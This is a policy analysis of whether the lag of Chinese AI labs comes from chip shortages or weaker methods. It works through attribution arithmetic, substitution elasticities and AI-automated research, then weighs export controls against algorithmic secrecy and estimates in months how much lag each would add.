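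Epoch AI suggests that a lab short of compute might take more risks on ideas like these because it has more to gain from a large saving, and its training runs are smaller, so it loses less if one fails. A leading lab with an enormous run at stake may prefer a recipe it knows will work. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for V3, though this probably overstates its share because labs tend to cite their own work.

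Labs with plenty of chips invent efficient methods too. Noam Shazeer of Google introduced multi-query attention in 2019, which cut the time one part of the network takes to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Such a speed-up saves a lot of money for a company with hundreds of millions of users, whether or not it is short of chips.

Publishing a method that saves compute may not help a lagging lab catch up. More efficient attention helps most with large models and long texts, so a leader that adopts DeepSeek's published work could gain more from it than DeepSeek does. A lab that wants to narrow the gap by saving compute has to keep its methods secret or keep finding new ones.

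A chip shortage makes it harder to estimate how the lagging lab would do with the leader's chips, because the shortage also affects what the lab learns. DeepSeek's measured efficiency includes whatever it learned from having to economise, though nobody has measured how much of that efficiency came from the shortage. If DeepSeek had had OpenAI's chips since 2023, it might have put less work into saving memory and learned more from large experiments. Epoch AI guesses that labs with more compute find new methods faster overall.

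### Why the order of attribution matters

When chips and methods reinforce each other, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between two labs into a part due to chips and a part due to methods. This would be true even if we could measure capability in units and observe all four combinations of the two labs' chips and methods.

| | Follower's methods | Leader's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chips | 2 | 3 |
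| Leader's chips | 4 | 10 |

The follower has 2 units and the leader has 10, so the gap is 8. If the follower gets the leader's chips first, it rises from 2 to 4, and the leader's methods then take it from 4 to 10, so chips account for 2 units of the gap and methods for 6. If it gets the methods first, it rises from 2 to 3, and the chips then take it from 3 to 10, so methods account for 1 unit and chips for 7. An analyst could therefore attribute most of the gap to either cause, with correct arithmetic, by choosing which to count first.

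The Shapley value, which Mertens and colleagues used to divide up model performance, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. Chips get (2 + 7) / 2 = 4.5 units and methods get (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5. Chips alone add 2 units, methods alone add 1, and the remaining 5 appear only when the follower has both. The Shapley value splits those 5 equally.

This is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing anything. Giving the follower the leader's chips would add 2 units, not 4.5, and leaving the leader with only the follower's chips would subtract 7. The equal split of the shared 5 units is a convention that no experiment could disprove.

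Taking logarithms solved this problem in the earlier example of a twentyfold gap, because chips multiplied effective compute by ten whichever methods the lab used. Here, chips multiply capability by 2 with the follower's methods and by 3.3 with the leader's, so the order matters even on a logarithmic scale. The Shapley shares from Mertens and colleagues don't show how strong this effect is, because their regression has no term for the interaction between compute and a developer's methods.

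Outsiders can observe only two of the four cells, the leader and the follower as they are. They have to estimate the other two, and the 5 shared units depend entirely on those estimates.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A chip shortage will do little lasting damage to a lab's methods if skilled researchers can replace experiments, for example by designing them more carefully or predicting from theory which ideas are worth testing. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which firms raise compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab can largely make up for less of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back research. At zero, a lab needs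 them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the labs used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu counted research compute in FLOP, they got a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

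They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. Each of these experiments takes more compute as models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean fixed proportions. The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions from the same 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

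Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much for research as for training in 2024. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate because, as they acknowledge, it fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every lab and year, so the data can't show how labs respond when that number changes. The first estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which changes the result from substitutes to mild complements.

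Under the second version, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips that also trains models a tenth of the size can run just as many experiments close in size to its own largest model. Its methods for models of that size could then improve as fast as the leader's, but it would fall behind in knowing how to train models as large as the leader's.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the evidence inconclusive and propose that labs give research teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The σ of 0.61 in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) isn't a third estimate, because he took it from Epoch AI's GATE model, it describes how well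 one research task can replace another, and his own model leaves out experiment compute.

The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve those predictions. But small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

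### AI systems that do research

AI models now do part of the research themselves, which gives labs a more direct way to turn chips into know-how. Chan and colleagues, who include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from the companies themselves, but they point to rapid change.

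Human expertise depends only loosely on chips, since a lab can hire a good engineer without buying any. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model. If it relies on its own models, each copy is also less capable than the leader's.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much productivity a lab loses by using a weaker model. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2025, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The top of the index rises 14 points a year, so a follower that is seven months behind has models about eight points weaker. By this estimate, better AI alone would make the leader's staff about twice as productive as the follower's. The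 true advantage is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and because a follower whose engineers can use Claude or GPT would lose less.

AI systems that do research also need the chips that experiments run on. If research needs AI researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, a lab that runs more AI researchers will only have more of them waiting for results. Tadepalli models another limit, in which a more capable AI spreads a fixed stock of chips over more kinds of work without adding research labour. In 80% of his simulations, progress depended more on how much work each chip could do than on how many kinds of task AI could handle. This suggests that a follower could have models good enough to do research but be unable to run enough of them.

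People still do much of the research work. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### The short-run and long-run effects of more chips

The short-run effect of more chips is the easier one to bound. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute got as much compute as the leader tomorrow and kept its own methods, its effective compute could rise about tenfold, or somewhat less if its engineers struggled to keep a much larger cluster busy. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold increase equals about 11 months of frontier progress. The gain could be larger or smaller if the follower's methods depend on scale, because nobody knows how well they would work at ten times the size.

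For the long run, we need a rule that connects research to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and compute efficiency have both been tripling every year. The simplest rule that fits is that a lab's efficiency is proportional to all the research it has ever done.

Suppose two labs start level and one loses 90% of its chips. If research requires researchers and compute in fixed proportions, that lab's research effort also falls by 90%. In the first year, the leader's total research grows from 1 to 3, while the follower adds a tenth as much and reaches 1.2. The leader is then 2.5 times as efficient as the follower. After three years, the totals are 27 and 3.6, and the leader is 7.5 times as efficient.

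The table repeats the calculation for three values of σ from Whitfill and Wu, with their negative estimate set to zero and researchers and compute given equal weight in research.

| σ | Follower's remaining research effort | Leader's efficiency advantage after 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually | Eventual gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.2× | 22× |
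| 0.89 | 29% | 1.9× | 3.1× | 3.4× | 34× |
| 0 | 10% | 2.5× | 7.5× | 10× | 100× |

The last column shows the eventual efficiency advantage multiplied by the original tenfold difference in chips. At twelvefold growth a year, these gaps equal 15 to 22 months of growth, compared with 11 months for the chips alone. The feedback could therefore increase the short-run effect by between a third and 100%.

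These figures are for a lab that learns nothing from others. If the follower picked up every new method as soon as the leader found it, no efficiency gap would open and the total gap would stay at tenfold. The total gap could be even smaller if scarcity made the follower more inventive than the leader. In the long run, a tenfold chip shortage is therefore likely to lead to a total gap of between tenfold and 100-fold, with the lower end more plausible for labs that read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

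At the same growth rate, the best Chinese models of 2026 are behind by a factor of only two to five in effective compute, although American labs have about ten times as many chips. Chinese labs may have made up the difference by putting a larger share of their chips into each training run, by learning from others, or by finding better methods of their own. A short lag therefore doesn't rule out a severe chip shortage.

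The upper figure of 100-fold assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did it, the figure would be higher, because a lab with better models would also improve its methods faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating, even with no additional chips or staff, if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point now raises it by 9%, and that this percentage is rising. Above 15%, a follower that had to rely on its own models and methods could fall further behind without limit, even if the ratio of its chips to the leader's never changed.

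## What the answer implies for export controls and for secrecy

A government choosing between chip controls and secrecy needs to know how many months each would add to the lag, and what drawbacks each would have. The cause of today's lag is a poor guide to what a new measure would do, though it supports a reasonable first guess that chip controls suit a lag caused by a chip shortage and secrecy suits one caused by weak methods.

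### How many months a measure would add

Suppose a measure divides the follower's effective compute by k. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the follower will reach any given capability later by:

months added = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

With g at 12, halving the follower's chips adds about 3.3 months to its lag (12 × 0.693 ÷ 2.485). Halving its compute efficiency adds the same amount, because effective compute is chips multiplied by efficiency. These figures don't depend on how much of the present lag each factor explains, so a follower that trails entirely because of weak methods would still fall 3.3 months further behind if it lost half its chips.

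The twelvefold rate combines fourfold growth in training compute with threefold growth in efficiency. Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold for training compute, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of efficiency growth, from about three- to fourfold. Any measure causes a shorter delay when the field moves faster. At the top of both ranges, g is 20 and a halving adds 2.8 months. MIRI forecast that catch-up efficiency would grow about 20-fold over the following year. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, that would mean a halving adds 1.9 months.

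An extra 3.3 months would lengthen Epoch AI's seven-month average lag for Chinese models by almost half, but 3.3 months is barely more than the usual measurement error.

A chip shortage probably delays a lab by less than the estimated 3.3 months at first and by more later. Early on, the lab can protect its main training run by cutting experiments, and a country can pool its chips in its best lab. CSIS argued that pooling would stop working once a single model needed millions of chips, which it expected by 2030. Over several years, the lost experiments could also halve the lab's efficiency, raising the delay to 6.7 months.

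Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States will have installed than Chinese firms can use under two policies Washington could choose. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The last column below converts the difference into months, assuming g is 12 and the leading labs' compute moves in line with the national totals.

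| Year and Chinese chip production | Looser policy | Stricter policy | Months added by stricter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7× | 12× | 2.6 |
| 2030, production grows slowly | 5× | 17× | 5.9 |
| 2030, production grows fast | 3× | 5× | 2.5 |

In these figures, China's factories affect the lag as much as American policy does. Under strict controls, fast growth in Chinese production would cut 5.9 months from the lag by 2030.

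### What it takes to carry out each measure

Only governments can impose chip controls, and much of the immediate cost falls on companies that sell chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts Nvidia's lost sales at $8 billion in a quarter.

Chinese companies also get around the controls. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of the difference is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A Chinese company can still legally build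 a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

A government can at least recover from a leak of chips. Chips age, so a follower needs new ones every few years, and closing a loophole late still limits the next purchase. However, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that export controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained.

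Secrecy is mostly up to the labs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a Georgetown University research centre, told the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary in April 2026 that algorithmic secrets are hard to keep (Toner, 2026). Such a secret may be a single sentence, she said, and researchers often carry these secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its models.

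RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for keeping methods secret. It lists 44 ways that methods can leak and defines five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programmes to catch insiders, and divided networks. At the top two levels, staff work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-standard vetting and face limits on travel and communication. Experts consulted for the report rated human spying and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from the least capable to the most. The central defence at the higher levels is therefore to divide up information so that few people know a whole method.

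A company probably can't reach those levels alone. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that labs have begun recruiting from American intelligence agencies. But former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies themselves had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

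Labs have to protect the finished model as well as the methods. Anyone who copies a model's parameters, a file that Toner puts at several terabytes, gets its capability without needing the compute or know-how to train it. This eliminates the lag for that model, whatever caused it, so securing the parameters is worthwhile even when the follower lacks only chips. RAND's plan for protecting methods assumes that a lab has already secured the parameters.

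### What a missing know-how gap could mean

If an analyst finds that a follower is just as efficient as the leader, whether the leader has secrets worth keeping still depends on how the follower got its methods.

A lagging lab may have invented the methods it uses. DeepSeek developed its compressed memory technique itself, so American secrecy had no bearing on it. Brookings notes that Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022, so Chinese researchers have plenty of capacity to invent. A lagging lab may also have read about the methods. A leading lab can stop publishing its own papers, but it can't withdraw the old ones or stop universities and rivals from publishing theirs. Z.ai, for example, adopted the sparse attention method that DeepSeek had described.

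If the follower hired people who knew the methods, secrecy helps only partly, by limiting how much each person knows. Paying researchers well may help more. Epoch AI observes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The fourth possibility is that the follower obtained the methods by theft or through careless talk. Secrecy could then matter a great deal even though the measured gap is zero. If the follower would have been half as efficient without the leaked methods, stopping the leaks could add 3.3 months to its lag, but only eventually, because the follower keeps the methods it already has.

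Outsiders can sometimes tell these cases apart. A lab that describes its trials of a method on smaller models, as DeepSeek did for V3's number format, probably did much of the work itself. If a lab suddenly uses an unpublished method soon after hiring from the company that had it, it probably did little of the work itself. Most cases are less clear, and a lab can get different methods in different ways.

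A large know-how gap can also have two explanations. Secrecy may be working, in which case relaxing it would shorten the leader's lead by months. Or the follower may lack tacit skill, which stolen documents wouldn't supply.

### What a chip shortage could mean

A follower can be short of chips for reasons that have little to do with export controls. Suppose it has a tenth of the leader's chips but could afford a fifth if they were freely available. The controls then account for a factor of two, or 3.3 months of the lag. Lack of money accounts for the remaining factor of five, or 7.8 months, and lifting the controls wouldn't change that.

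We can't tell from spending figures how much of a lab's lag comes from a lack of money. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and he attributes this to Chinese companies being unable to get the chips to fill them. That is plausible for ByteDance, which has large profits, but less so for start-ups with little revenue.

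The shortage may also come from poor domestic chips. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, and IFP adds that the Ascend's software often malfunctions, especially in large clusters. American and allied restrictions on chipmaking machines partly explain the small supply of domestic chips. A government could loosen these restrictions while keeping those on the chips themselves, or the reverse. Beijing's own import bans also contribute to the shortage.

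### The case for tighter chip controls

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese labs have world-class researchers and that a lack of compute holds them back. It credits talent, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation with keeping their lag short. In the paper's first scenario, Washington blocks the last three, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the second, Washington doesn't block them, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread around the world.

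Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is ambitious but not absurd. Widening the lag from seven months to 12 would take a further 2.8-fold cut in the follower's effective compute, and widening it to 24 would take a 34-fold cut. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the compute gap. If distillation had been giving the follower two to five times as much effective compute, also ending it completely would bring the total cut to between four- and tenfold and the lag to 14 to 18 months. The upper end of Anthropic's range would need something more, such as AI research that speeds up faster in the lab with more chips.

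That calculation assumes complete success, and the part about distillation is doubtful. Toner accepts the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The paper itself says that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need to compete, which weakens the claim that export controls explain the shortage. Anthropic also competes with these labs and would gain if they fell behind. Rhodium Group identifies another motive, since those who want to slow American AI development for safety can do so more comfortably if China slows too.

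This side's best evidence is the tenfold compute gap that Pilz and Khan report between the leading labs. Their institute, IFP, which campaigns for stricter controls, had earlier opposed H200 sales, arguing that exports would add to China's compute without slowing its chipmakers. It reasoned that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so an imported chip wouldn't replace a domestic one, and that Beijing would make companies buy Chinese chips whatever Washington did. If supplies were tight, making H200s for China would also use memory and packaging that newer chips for American labs need.

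But a tenfold gap doesn't show how large the gap would be without controls. IFP also expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, but shipments stalled because Beijing hadn't approved them. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 a negotiating tactic. After most of a year in which Washington was willing to license the H200, the refusal looks more like a real preference for self-reliance. If so, US permission to sell matters less than either side assumed, at least for chips that Beijing can stop at the border.

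### The case that controls backfire

In testimony published by Brookings, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it. Chan also thinks scarcity has pushed Chinese labs to work harder on efficiency, for example by storing a model's parameters in less precise formats. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from the sales, makes a related argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

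*Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and denies that the controls give any durable advantage. It relies partly on a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms. That is weak evidence about AI labs, which use chips but don't make them.

For the efficiency argument to hold, a lab that lost half its chips would have to become twice as efficient as it would have been with all of them, and keep the new methods from the leader. Anthropic replies that finding such methods itself takes compute.

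McGuire offers the most detailed rebuttal on domestic chips, estimating that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the high-end public estimates, its output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's published plans also show its 2026 chips having less processing power than its best 2025 chip. Anthropic adds that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls began. Chan later reported that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, but this doesn't overturn McGuire's rebuttal, because McGuire's aggressive case had already allowed for two million Huawei chips.

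McGuire's forecast ends in 2027, but the disagreement is mainly about what happens later. In Rhodium Group's figures for 2030, strict controls with fast growth in Chinese production lead to a fivefold gap, and so does a looser policy with slow growth. If the controls cause the fast growth, they gain nothing by 2030, although they would have widened the gap in 2027. If production would have grown fast anyway, they still add 2.5 months. Nobody knows how much of the growth the controls cause. The two positions are therefore compatible for the next year or two, when controls probably slow China down. A government that cares most about that period has the stronger reason to tighten them.

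### The case against relying on secrecy

Some critics think secrecy slows the leader. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for methods than for model files, because methods come up in daily conversation. If strict rules cut the pace of research by a quarter, a threefold gain in efficiency would take 16 months instead of 12, and the leader would lose three months of progress every year.

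If efficiency triples each year and every method reaches the follower after six months, the leader keeps a 1.7-fold advantage, worth 2.7 months. Keeping each method secret for a full year would raise this to threefold, or 5.3 months, but the slower research would cancel the extra 2.7 months in about two years. The quarter is an invented figure, and the gain is an upper bound because it assumes that the follower invents nothing. Still, the example shows why moderate measures are easier to justify than severe ones.

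Others say that secrecy can't last. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the United States once restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the rules by 2000. The paper predicts that the movement of AI experts between countries will have a similar effect. But encryption was useful to an adversary for decades, whereas an AI method may be out of date in a year. A lab that keeps finding new methods therefore still gains something by keeping each one secret for only six months.

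Secrecy could also lead other labs to become more secretive. Alibaba has already moved towards keeping more of its models closed. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their methods too, American labs would lose improvements they now get for free.

The essay series Situational Awareness argues that enormous investments in AI are worth nothing if China can steal the models or the key secrets behind them. This is right about stolen models, but it exaggerates the effect of stolen methods, since a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would still trail after learning every method. Parrack shares the worry about theft but concludes that the United States should rely on its lead in chips, because labs aren't currently on course to withstand a determined state and so the lead in research isn't secure. Parrack estimates that an American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute does research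 about 1.9 times as fast, which would let it rebuild a lead in methods after a leak.

Companies could keep their training methods private and still share safety information with the public, the government or an independent auditor. That information could include test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and how much of their research AI does. Toner argues that these overlap little with the trade secrets a rival would want.

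### What to expect in each case

In the table, a large gap means a several-fold difference, and a small gap means close to parity. The figures in months assume that effective compute grows twelvefold each year.

| Compute gap | Know-how gap | Tighter chip controls | Stronger secrecy | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | About 3.3 months for each halving of the best lab's chips, and more over several years | Preserves the know-how part of the lag, worth 3.3 months for each twofold advantage | Good on the direction of both effects, poor on the number of months |
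| Large | Small | As above | Several months if the follower has been copying, almost nothing if it invents its own methods | Fair for controls, poor for secrecy until the source of the methods is known |
| Small | Large | Up to 3.3 months per halving, but the follower may have chips that controls can't reach | Protects most of the lag, unless the follower lacks practice more than information | Poor for controls, fair for secrecy |
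| Small | Small | Could create a lag if the follower depends on foreign chips | Could create a lag only through methods not yet discovered or shared | Poor for both |
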